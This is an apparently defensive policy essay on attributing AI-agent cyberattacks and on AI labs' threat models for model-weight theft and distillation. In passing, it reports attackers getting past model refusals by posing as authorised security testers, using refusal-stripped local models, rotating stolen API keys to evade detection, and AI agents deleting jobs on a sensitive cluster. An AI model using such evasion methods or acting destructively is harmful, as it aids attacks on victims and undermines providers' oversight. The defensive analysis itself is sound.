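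TeamT5 named the groups' sponsor despite that gap, presumably because it had other evidence about them. A known group that adopts a new tool can still be identified by its older habits, servers and targets, but a new operator, like the one in Taiwan, has no such record. The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not account for all of it. The groups could also have received new orders, or TeamT5 could have become better at spotting them.

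On 26 August the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms built by a group called QTFY. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and attacked them, and QTRouter hid where the traffic came from. The targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, according to The Hacker News (2026). None of this required AI agents. QScan was an ordinary automated scanner that processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024.

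In this case, the US government could say who was responsible. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), attributes the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company founded in 2018. The company did business with units of China's Ministry of State Security, and the group's members included former soldiers. An email account in the group's name had received complaints about its attacks, including one in August 2020 that attacking healthcare in a pandemic was "just wrong". Technical details of traffic from Chinese addresses also indicated that both the group and Chinese government personnel had used QTRouter.

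The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* adds that, according to a Justice Department affidavit, the main users were the security ministry and the Chinese army. That makes QTFY a contracted actor, and the evidence for this is much better than for most groups described that way. The advisory has at least one clerical error (its table of business partners gives the same Chinese company name for three different organisations), but this does not affect the evidence about Xinjiuwei itself.

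The advisory does not show who ordered each attack. QTFY's members also bought and sold attack code and access to victims' networks on freelance markets. They may have broken into some networks for a client and others in the hope of finding a buyer. Proof that a contractor works for a state therefore does not prove that the state ordered a particular intrusion.

QTFY designed QTRouter to defeat attribution. It passed traffic through commercial proxy services and hijacked household devices, so a victim who traced an attack might find somebody's home router. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported a British warning that Chinese groups had recently moved from their own systems to networks of this kind. But QTFY still needed central servers to manage its network. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, explains that QScan and QTRouter contained hard-coded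 domain names that could be seized. The group also put its initials in domain names, product names and an email address. Investigators had eight years of activity to study, compared with four days in the Taiwan case.

### How AI weakens each clue

Analysts used to treat skill as a sign of state involvement, because few others could pay for a large team of specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic said that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was behind an operation. Its best example is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

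Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operation that used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Acronis traced the attacks to a lone operator based in Taiwan, who probably wanted money. An analyst who knew only the scale of the operation and that it had targeted Taiwan's emergency services might well have suspected China.

These cases were hand-picked, so they show that an individual can now run such an operation, but not how often it happens. An attacker's skill may also still show in how carefully they behave. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses SilkParasite, a group that attacked governments in Central Asia. It regularly changed its servers and encryption keys, and installed each part of its malware only when needed. Uren sees this as the mark of a professional espionage group. Such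 patience takes time and brings no quick profit, so it is probably still a better clue to the kind of attacker involved than technical ability is.

Language is now weaker evidence of who is behind an attack, because a model writes fluently in whatever language its operator chooses. It can even produce slang like that in the Careto malware, which Kaspersky took as a sign of a native speaker. The instructions people type to their agents are better evidence than what the agents write, though they can also mislead. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that the operator of a group called Silent Lynx used Russian to give orders to an agent. The security firm CloudSEK linked the group to Kazakhstan with medium confidence, partly because test connections came from a home internet provider there. It found no connection to the Kazakh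 government.

Small habits may last longer as clues to an attacker's language. Cisco Talos found that an attacker who had divided 170,000 web addresses into 17 files used the letter "w" to mean 10,000, after the Chinese character for that number. Someone faking a Chinese origin might not think to use this shorthand, though a model trained on Chinese text could have learned it. Even a reliable language clue doesn't show who the attacker works for. Cisco Talos describes this attacker as highly capable and Chinese-speaking, but found that it made money from search-engine fraud.

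Analysts used to link malware to an author by its code style, because programmers repeat themselves. SilkParasite had seven remote-access programs, five of them new to researchers, written in several programming languages. Bitdefender, the firm that investigated, noticed that two of the programs had the same overall design, although one was in Go and the other in C++. It suspected that somebody had given an AI the same written specification twice. Leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys also suggested AI-assisted work.

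Bitdefender was still able to cluster the seven programs, but it relied on similarities in their design rather than their code. Uren expects clustering to become much harder if other groups work this way. AI-written code may have a recognisable style, as the prose in Desai and colleagues' experiment did, but that style would identify the model rather than the attacker, and thousands of unrelated people may use the same model.

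Working hours are an even weaker clue when software does the work. The students and other operators of GTG-10007 had agents that kept collecting material and looking for software flaws while the operators were away. The attack in Taiwan lasted from a Wednesday to a Saturday, which is too short to reveal a weekly routine even if people had done everything. Investigators can still study when someone issues orders or approves a step, if they can separate those actions from the agents' activity. They will have very few to study if an operator gives one order in the morning and reads the results at night.

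Stolen access keys make account records weaker evidence of who ran an attack. A key is a code that lets a company's software use a model, with the use billed to the company. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key, run attacks at the owner's expense and make the owner appear responsible. GTG-50029 operated for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that its requests blended in with those of real customers.

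When an attacker uses a stolen key, the name, payment card and address on the account belong to an innocent company. The provider can ask the company which requests it made and how somebody might have stolen the key, but the answers may explain the theft without identifying the thief. Resellers also make attribution harder. One group, GTG-50021, sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. An attacker who bought from such a seller could name the wrong model in its own notes.

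### Open-weight models and the missing provider

An attacker who uses stolen keys misleads the provider about who is sending the requests, but the provider still has those requests and may eventually work out that somebody else sent them. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider receives the requests, so none can notice an attack in progress, compare accounts or warn the next target. A ban is also impossible, because nobody can recall the attacker's copy of the weights.

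Users of an open-weight model can run it privately or send requests to a company that hosts it. DeepSeek's models, for example, are available through DeepSeek's own service and through other companies. The host may then have records, but investigators need its cooperation to see them. Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal uses of their products. The Chinese authorities might have access to records that foreign investigators cannot get. In the Taiwan case, Dream could not determine which model the attacker had used (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*), so it would not have known whom to ask for records.

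Attackers who avoid commercial providers can still meet refusals. The BOSSAI operator first tried commercial models, which helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to carry out any attacks. Chinese open-source models refused too, and their replies even included lectures on computer crime law. This is hard to reconcile with the view of TeamT5's chief analyst, quoted by Lee, that DeepSeek has "very low cyber guardrails". Differences in the models and the wording of requests may explain the discrepancy. The Taiwan attackers, for example, got past refusals by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test.

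The BOSSAI operator eventually used local models altered to remove their refusals. These models were less capable, and the operator had limited computing power to run them. They made many mistakes and skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their instructions. For now, an attacker without much money gives up some capability in exchange for privacy. A state can buy better hardware and adapt models itself, so it probably gives up less.

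### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect of weaker clues. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a particular state carried out an attack, through its own staff or a contractor. Before looking at the clues, the analyst puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent.

Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue would be if the state were responsible than if somebody else were. A ratio of 4 for language means that the analyst would expect to see this language four times as often in the state's attacks as in other people's. A ratio of 1 means that the clue is worthless. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by all the ratios:

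final odds = starting odds × language × hours × infrastructure × code

| | People do the work | Agents do the work | Agents, with hidden infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Working hours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Code | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All ratios multiplied | 600 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Final odds | 150 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Probability | 99% | 82% | 47% |

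In the middle column, three of the four clues have lost most of their value, but one good clue about infrastructure still makes the state the likely culprit. If the attacker also hides behind hijacked devices, the analyst can no longer say the state is more likely than not responsible. This is why QTFY's fixed domains were so useful to investigators, and why contractors build tools like QTRouter.

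The starting odds matter more when the clues are weak. An analyst who started at 1 to 1 because the victim was Taiwan would reach 78 per cent with the clues in the last column. The two analysts would both exceed 99 per cent with the clues in the first column, despite their different starting odds.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that once the analyst assumes the state was or was not responsible, seeing one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. Real clues often aren't independent. A person who lives in China is likely both to write Chinese and to work Chinese hours, whoever employs them, so counting both clues in full overstates the case that the state was responsible. In the first column, if the hours added nothing to the language clue, the probability would fall only from 99.3 to 98 per cent, because the other clues are strong. Forgery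 is a bigger danger, since whoever plants one clue will probably plant others. AI makes this easier, because one set of instructions can determine an agent's language, coding style and working hours.

### What agents leave behind

AI-run attacks also leave evidence that earlier investigators seldom had. Human hackers can remember a plan or discuss it in person, but agents need written instructions, and they need notes on what they have already done to continue a job the next day. Anyone who obtains those files may be able to read the targets, the reasoning and the failures in order. Dream found its archive online, and CloudSEK found an exposed server with more than a dozen gigabytes of Silent Lynx's data. The data showed that the operator sent commands to the agent from a phone through a Telegram account, and that account could help identify someone.

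Such records also help analysts to connect and separate cases. Trend Micro had obtained leaked conversations between an attacker and an AI agent, which described break-ins at six Mexican government bodies in the days around New Year 2026. When others published a report on similar attacks, its indicators of compromise allowed Trend Micro to confirm that the same group was involved. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, distinguishes two campaigns that had different servers, tools and targets, although both involved Chinese-speaking operators using commercial models. Clustering can therefore work even when the language and the choice of AI are the same.

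Providers have gone further and identified people, such as the two students in GTG-10007. Anthropic also traced an account in the Central African Republic to Politology, a propaganda organisation that had belonged to the Wagner mercenary group and that analysts believe Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls. The user was producing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The research project All Eyes on Wagner provided the first tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic called the operation state-directed, and its case is stronger than most because outside researchers knew the organisation and the people.

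In the worked example, one strong piece of evidence can restore much of the lost confidence in the attribution. Suppose a recovered file named a company that works for the state, and the analyst gave this a likelihood ratio of 20, another invented number. The odds in the last column would rise from 0.9:1 to 18:1, and the probability from 47 to 95 per cent.

But Dream had 1,395 files and found nothing of that kind. Agents need to know what to attack, but not who is paying. A careful operator can also delete the files or keep them on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. Most of these finds depended on someone leaving a server or archive open, so they are a poor sample of how the best operators behave. An attacker could even have an agent write hundreds of false notes that point to another country. Investigators can check such notes against the victims' records, but that will expose only false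 claims about the attack itself, not about who ordered it.

### Visibility and deterrence

Lee argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. American providers watch for misuse, close accounts and publish what they find. Hackers increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards, and no equivalent reports cover that use. Lee considers TeamT5's finding more consequential than the Taiwan attack because established state groups are moving to tools that American companies cannot monitor. The number of attacks is growing, and governments have taken no concrete steps in response.

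The argument is strong for cases like GTG-1002, which the public knows about only because a provider read the requests. It is less convincing about attribution in general. Investigators identified QTFY without a model provider's help, and Taiwan's government noticed the July attack on its own networks. If every attacker used a private model, defenders would lose a valuable source that is only a few years old, but they would keep the ones they relied on before.

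Lee also describes how people in Taiwan have become used to the problem. In meetings there in July, Lee kept hearing, without apparent alarm, that government networks had faced 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day in 2024. The official figure for 2025 was 2.63 million. These totals are a poor measure of the danger because automated systems can easily produce them. QScan alone handled over two million tasks in a day, though some only collected web pages. Four days of work by the eight agents that stole the personnel records would barely change the total.

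Punishment has been slow even when the evidence was good. QTFY scanned the US Department of Energy in May 2018, and by November 2019 its email account was receiving complaints about its attacks. The seizure came almost seven years later. US investigators may have pieced together the early attacks only later, but limited visibility does not explain all of the delay. Uren does not expect Beijing to give up such networks because they are too useful.

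AI may do more to weaken deterrence by helping attackers recover faster from exposure. Bitdefender published detailed indicators for SilkParasite, and Uren thinks this would once have set the group back significantly. With AI helping to write new malware, it can probably return fairly soon. Mandiant's 2013 report stopped a Chinese unit's known activity for 41 days. If a group can replace its tools in a week, naming it achieves much less unless other consequences follow, such as arrests, lost contracts or sanctions that its employer notices.

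### What a defender, a prosecutor and a government need to know

A defender can often act without knowing who the attacker is. The Taiwanese agencies had to replace weak passwords and close exposed systems, whoever had found them. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that defenders can find and fix many of these weaknesses before an AI agent finds them. Attribution helps a defender later to judge whether the attacker will come back and what it will want. For that purpose, a probability of 47 per cent is high enough to justify preparing for a state attacker.

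The evidence a prosecutor needs depends on the step. To seize QTFY's domains, the Justice Department had to show probable cause to believe that criminals had used them, according to The Washington Times (2026). That standard is far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt and does not require a suspect in custody. Criminal charges require individual defendants, such as the 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers the Justice Department charged in an earlier case. In the Taiwan case, a prosecutor would have a detailed record of the crime but nobody to charge, unless the files or the servers led to a person.

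Before one government responds to another, it has to know how the other state was involved. A protest over stolen data means something different if the state ordered the theft than if a contractor it sometimes employs acted on its own initiative. The government may have intercepts or informants that settle the matter privately, but it also has to persuade allies who cannot see that evidence. If its attributions were correct 82 per cent of the time, nearly one accusation in five would be wrong, which might be acceptable for a confidential warning but would be reckless for retaliation.

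It also needs to know what the people it exposes fear. Hamid Kashfi, a researcher who follows Iranian hackers, told Uren that some of them had treated being named in US sanctions as a "stamp of approval" and that some had received rewards for it at home. In August 2026 the US Treasury tried something different, announcing that two hackers who worked for Iran's intelligence ministry had also broken into an Iranian telecommunications company for their own profit. Kashfi thought this could cause them trouble with their employers. Uren was less sure, because the Treasury had put the claim in the middle of a 5,300-word press release and offered no evidence for it.

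## Late 2026: the threat models in use and what they leave out

Anthropic set out which attackers it prepares for in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, Anthropic designed its protections for model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days out of scope, and added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

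### The attackers developers plan for

Anthropic calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, though its name is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic based its security measures on a threat model covering threat actors, the assets they might want and the ways they might attack.

"Out of scope" means that Anthropic does not claim its controls would hold against a state. It does not imply that Anthropic would ignore a theft by a state or that the controls would not hinder one. The wording also excludes states based on the methods they use. A state unit that logs in with a stolen password uses no novel zero-day, so ASL-3 should arguably stop it. But if the password fails, the unit can try a zero-day next, so the distinction offers defenders limited reassurance. The line between ordinary and sophisticated insiders is also hard to draw. Linwei Ding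 would presumably count as unsophisticated, since a judge called his theft feeble, but he took 14,000 pages from Google.

The August report lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware keys for logging in and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Several resemble measures on RAND's SL3 list. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and, as ai.rud.is notes, did not identify which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two-person rule, for example, has exceptions.

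Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends more for the industry than Anthropic promises to do alone. The policy lists what every frontier developer should do as models become more capable, and what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' decisions. The table covers the three thresholds that involve human attackers.

| What the models can do | Attackers in the industry-wide recommendation | Recommended security for weights | Anthropic's own plan |
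|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
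| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Groups backed by top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4 | Research on extreme security, and central records of AI development |

Anthropic says it has not committed to the recommendations by itself because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A summary of the policy's third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds RAND's finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and needs help from national security agencies. For model weights, RAND's finding is the more convincing reason, because a company can improve its security without waiting for its rivals, although strict security slows research.

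In its safety roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. RAND's SL4 depends on physically separate installations, and in May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the corresponding physical security. Its models may therefore reach the third threshold before Anthropic has the protection it recommends for them.

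Other developers have made similar promises in more general terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found that each developer commits to protecting its weights against increasingly sophisticated adversaries as its models become more dangerous. The policies also set conditions for halting development if protections prove insufficient. But "increasingly sophisticated" does not identify an attacker, so a developer could honour that commitment for years by getting better at stopping criminals without ever being ready for an intelligence service.

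Anthropic's formal threat models also leave out offensive hacking, the activity on which it has published the most intelligence. Its policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Hacking has no threshold or risk rating, although it influenced much of the August report, as ai.rud.is points out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) finds this odd but understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough. The policy is meant for the most severe harms, and Anthropic handles other misuse under separate rules.

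Anthropic's policy names threat intelligence as a way to keep assessing jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's February risk report also lists it among the protections against weapons misuse. Neither use requires an estimate of how often a state will try to steal the model's weights, or which state is most likely to do it.

### The December assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. The main finding, which came from two people familiar with the matter, is that both companies are at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently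 verify the newspaper's account.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the rating was too low. An outside reviewer can miss a secret control, but can also miss a copy of the weights left on a poorly protected server. The dispute also matters little to the main question, because Anthropic had already said in August that its protections did not extend to the most capable state attackers, and no published account places either company at SL4.

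Whether the companies fully meet SL3 still matters, because a company just below it may fail to stop even criminal gangs and dishonest employees. "Just below" could mean that a company lacks one minor measure or that it has left a whole route of attack open.

Better security would be expensive. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate systems from external networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta adds that such measures could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. The assessments give her argument some support, but to decide which measure to pay for first, a company needs an estimate of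 who is likely to attack and how, which a rating does not provide.

### A threat model for an invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model, rents computing power from two cloud companies and sells access to the model online. About 50 of its employees can work directly with the weights. Its security team considers three actors.

| | State hacking unit | Recruited employee | Company buying hidden access |
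|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Skilled staff, a stock of zero-days and a year to spend | Legitimate access and knowledge of the systems, perhaps with a state's help | Money, many accounts and engineers who can train models |
| Intent | To run the model for its government | Money, a better job, conviction or fear | Cheaper training data and a better product |
| Opportunity | Two suppliers with their own weaknesses, and software with unknown flaws | Daily work with the weights and internal documents | A service open to anyone who can pay |
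| Likely route | A supplier or stolen log-in, then zero-days if that fails | Gradual copying, or taking documents instead of weights | Resellers and accounts under false names |
| Main control | Few copies of the weights and a hard limit on outgoing data | Approval by two people and alarms for unusual copying | Identity checks and linking accounts to one buyer |
| Public evidence | Espionage in many industries, but no confirmed theft of frontier weights | Court cases, but no proven state direction at an AI developer | Detailed accusations against named companies |

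The limit on outgoing data is worth putting in place early because it hinders both the hacking unit and the employee. It does not stop the third actor, who needs only the answers that the laboratory sells. One state could also order a break-in, recruit an engineer and tolerate companies that copy the model, so the three columns may not describe separate enemies.

The team also has to define what counts as a theft. This is fairly simple for weights, since the attacker either has a usable copy or doesn't, but distillation happens gradually. In its August report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collected roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and used them to make a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Unlike the totals in the public accusations, this measure includes the benefit to the attacker.

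A definition like this also lets the team test its controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts to see how much its defences reduced the benefit of copying. The defences include shortening and rewriting the reasoning that customers see. With the defences in place, the copies improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In July the defences covered only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

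### How intelligence changes the estimate

The team can now attach numbers to the state hacking unit. All the figures in this example are invented. The calculation multiplies the number of attempts expected each year by the probability that an attempt succeeds:

expected thefts per year = attempts per year × probability of success

| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Expected thefts per year | Average time between thefts |
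|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.3 | 50% | 0.15 | About 7 years |
| After evidence of fewer attempts | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 20 years |
| After adding a control | 0.3 | 10% | 0.03 | About 33 years |
| Both | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 100 years |

The new evidence in the second row changes only the laboratory's estimate of its risk. If that evidence is wrong and the state still makes 0.3 attempts a year, the real risk remains 0.15, even though the laboratory's documents now give 0.05. The control in the third row lowers the risk itself, even if the team has misjudged the state's interest, provided that the control works as well as the team thinks.

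Intelligence is valuable when it changes a decision. Suppose the control costs $5 million a year and the laboratory would lose $100 million from a theft. At 0.3 attempts a year, the control prevents 0.12 thefts a year (0.15 − 0.03) and saves an average of $12 million, so it is worth buying. At 0.1 attempts, it prevents 0.04 thefts (0.05 − 0.01) and saves $4 million, less than it costs. The team should work hard to find out which rate is closer to the truth. The decision changes at 0.125 attempts a year, or one every eight years.

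If a theft would cost society $10 billion instead, the control pays for itself with just one attempt every 800 years. No intelligence service could reliably distinguish a state that attacks once in 800 years from one that never does, and the laboratory doesn't need that distinction to make its decision. This also explains part of Neuberger's argument, because the company bears its own $100 million loss but much of the larger cost would fall on other people. A level of security that is sensible for the company can therefore be much too low for everyone else.

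If the laboratory has seen no attacks, that is weaker evidence of a low attack rate than it may seem. In the earlier made-up example of intrusions, the laboratory notices only one attempt in twenty. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate of 0.3 a year, the chance that it notices none in three years is about 95.6 per cent. At 0.1 a year, the chance is 98.5 per cent. These chances are so close that three years without a detected attempt give almost no evidence about which rate is right. If the laboratory noticed every attempt, the chances would be 41 and 74 per cent, and detecting none would be reasonable evidence of the lower rate, so better detection improves the threat model as well as the defence.

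The simple calculation also assumes that attackers do not adapt. Suppose that after the laboratory makes hacking harder, the state redirects half of its 0.3 attempts to recruiting employees, which still succeeds half the time. The expected number of thefts is then 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.09, rather than 0.03, so the control prevents only half as many thefts as the table suggests. Anthropic similarly says in the August report that the incentive to steal weights grows as it closes other ways of getting at its models. Measures against distillation may thus make a break-in more attractive to a buyer with the means or with a government willing to help.

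### Planning from observed attackers

A laboratory can choose the numbers in its threat model by looking at what real attackers have done. This works best when an incident reveals a route of attack that others can close quickly. Any developer that read how GTG-50020 stole access keys through an AI vendor could check its own vendors the same week, with little effort. Reports that people have applied for jobs under false identities are equally useful, because employers can check documents more carefully and meet applicants in person.

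Reports of real misuse can also show a team which number to change, if they describe how AI helps attackers and not only that attackers use it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) assesses what attackers gain from AI in speed, scale and depth, and concludes that they can operate faster and more widely with fewer resources. In the invented laboratory's calculation, speed and scale would mainly raise the number of attempts, while depth (getting further into a target) would raise the probability of success.

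This approach misses routes that nobody has reported. In 2026 Anthropic corrected its February risk report, acknowledging that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outside contractors use these platforms to judge models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by April a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They had access to that model for about two weeks.

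Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, as Google had in Ding's case. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the weights, and nothing published suggests they worked for a state. But a state could have recruited a contractor with the same access, and Anthropic would not have found that possibility in a list of earlier attacks on its weights. Observed cases can also point a company towards the wrong country, as the Alfozan case showed.

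### Planning from the worst plausible attacker

The alternative is to ask what the most capable plausible attacker could do, even if nobody has seen it happen. This is most useful for defences that take years to build. A company that needs a physically separate installation or a new kind of chip cannot wait for the first theft to start work, and it cannot recall the weights afterwards. Anthropic's August report names two trends that strengthen the case for starting early. The company is adding computing capacity from suppliers with uneven security, and models are improving faster than defences. Because of these trends, records of past attacks describe smaller systems and weaker models than the ones that now need protecting.

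But planning for a top-priority state operation can take staff away from fixing more ordinary weaknesses. Anthropic had meant to finish the first phase of its research on extreme security by 15 May 2026, but moved the date to 30 September to concentrate on a long list of improvements across the company, which it judged would do more for safety. That was probably sensible, since an isolated network would not have closed the flaw that the contractors used. By October Anthropic had added physical security at data centres to the list, and it aims to finish a strong majority of the improvements by July 2027.

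The worst case can also be too demanding to guide decisions. If no developer can withstand a leading state, a company may exclude such states and plan for easier opponents. Thezvi criticises Anthropic for doing this while it holds an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the August report, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The criticism is reasonable, because "cannot guarantee to stop" covers a wide range of chances that an attacker will succeed. A control that lowers a state's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent does not put the state in scope, but it prevents four out of five thefts that would otherwise succeed. A company that reports only which attackers are in scope gets no credit for such a control and has little reason to build it.

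Anthropic says developers should match their security at the highest threshold to the "strongest plausible threat actors" outside a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Applying this standard would also require intelligence, because somebody would have to judge which states are plausible attackers and whether an agreement restrains them. States spy on their allies and treaty partners, so membership alone would be weak evidence of harmless intent.

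The two approaches suit different decisions. A laboratory should plan its buildings, networks and the number of copies of its weights around the worst plausible attacker, because these take years to change and the losses could be enormous. Recent incidents are a better guide to alarms, vendor checks and which job applications to examine first, since the laboratory can change these in days. The contractor incident suggests that whenever a new group receives access to a model, the security team should ask what a hostile member could reach, without waiting for a real case.

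### Why better estimates are hard to get

The government probably has the best evidence about the attempt rate, which the companies mostly cannot see. According to Mehta, Rosen argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise. An agency may know that a foreign service has been ordered to obtain a particular model but be unable to warn the developer without endangering the source. Even if the head of security has a clearance, the engineers who must rebuild a system may not, so the company may have to order expensive changes without explaining them.

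However, the laboratory in the example needs to know only whether 0.1 or 0.3 attempts a year is closer to the truth, and perhaps whether to expect a break-in or a recruitment. It does not need to know the source. An agency could supply the estimate as a range with a confidence level and a date. The company would have to trust the estimate because it could not check it. The mistakes in the September advisory on distillation show why some companies would want to see at least part of the evidence.

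Companies also have reasons to withhold what they know. Describing an intrusion can help other attackers, worry customers, provide material for a lawsuit or reveal a valuable design to a competitor. Suspicions about people are even more sensitive. A laboratory that wrongly warns another that an applicant may be a spy could end an innocent person's career, and privacy or employment law may forbid sharing the name. US law has protected some sharing of technical threat information, but technical indicators are little help against an employee who uses a legitimate log-in.

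Shared profiles of actors could avoid some of these problems. A profile might record what a group can do, what it wants and which routes it has used, with a confidence level for each entry. Several laboratories could contribute without revealing which of them had an incident. TrendAI's comparison of groups from four countries is an early public example, though it covers how they adopt AI more than how they might steal it. Each profile would need an expiry date, because a judgement about a group's skill can become outdated as soon as the group starts using a better model.

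Published documents also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's September threat report covers cases from December 2025 onwards, so some of its information was about nine months old when it appeared. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. By the end of a six-month interval, readers could be relying on an assessment that is seven months old. Anthropic will publish an extra analysis between reports for a significantly more capable or riskier model. The policy has no similar requirement for a new attacker, so evidence that a state had started targeting model weights would not by itself require an update.

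### Intelligence hires, vetting and sharing

Companies have tried to make up for missing intelligence by hiring people who used to produce it. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and in August 2025 made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

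Former officials know how intelligence services recruit sources and how an investigation can go wrong. Hiring them should improve a company's estimates of what attackers can do and which routes they are likely to take. Former officials are much less help in judging attackers' current intent, because they normally lose access to new reporting and cannot pass on the secrets they remember. Hiring them is therefore a poor substitute for the classified assessments Rosen wants companies to receive, although it may make agencies more willing to talk to the company.

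The companies have also changed their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. These measures fit the known cases, most of which involved employees. They would do nothing about a customer in another country who copies a model, and little about a hacking unit.

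There is hardly any public evidence of how well these controls work. Anthropic identified some applicants with false identities, but nobody outside the company can tell what share of such applicants it caught. OpenAI's staff found the recording device after about two days, much sooner than Google discovered Ding's copying. But a hidden device and a series of uploads are very different things to look for, and the suspect had already worked at OpenAI for more than a year. Nobody knows how many people the controls have deterred.

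Anthropic wants AI to do more of its monitoring. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also wants a system that can investigate cyberattacks on some of its products with minimal or no human involvement. In the August report, Anthropic described an incident in which AI agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Its automated monitoring did not cover the employee who started the agents. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, so an insider who copied files and deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed. It acknowledged that its monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on such clusters.

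Sharing bodies have fewer results to show so far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, has called for stronger partnerships with government and better channels for sharing information. It argues that the latest models' abilities should not have surprised policymakers, given the earlier trend. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts for their priorities, a similar demand ranked near the top. Neither is evidence that sharing has prevented a theft, which would be hard to show even if it had. A sharing body could at least publish how many warnings it sent, how quickly members received them, and how many members found the same activity on their own systems.

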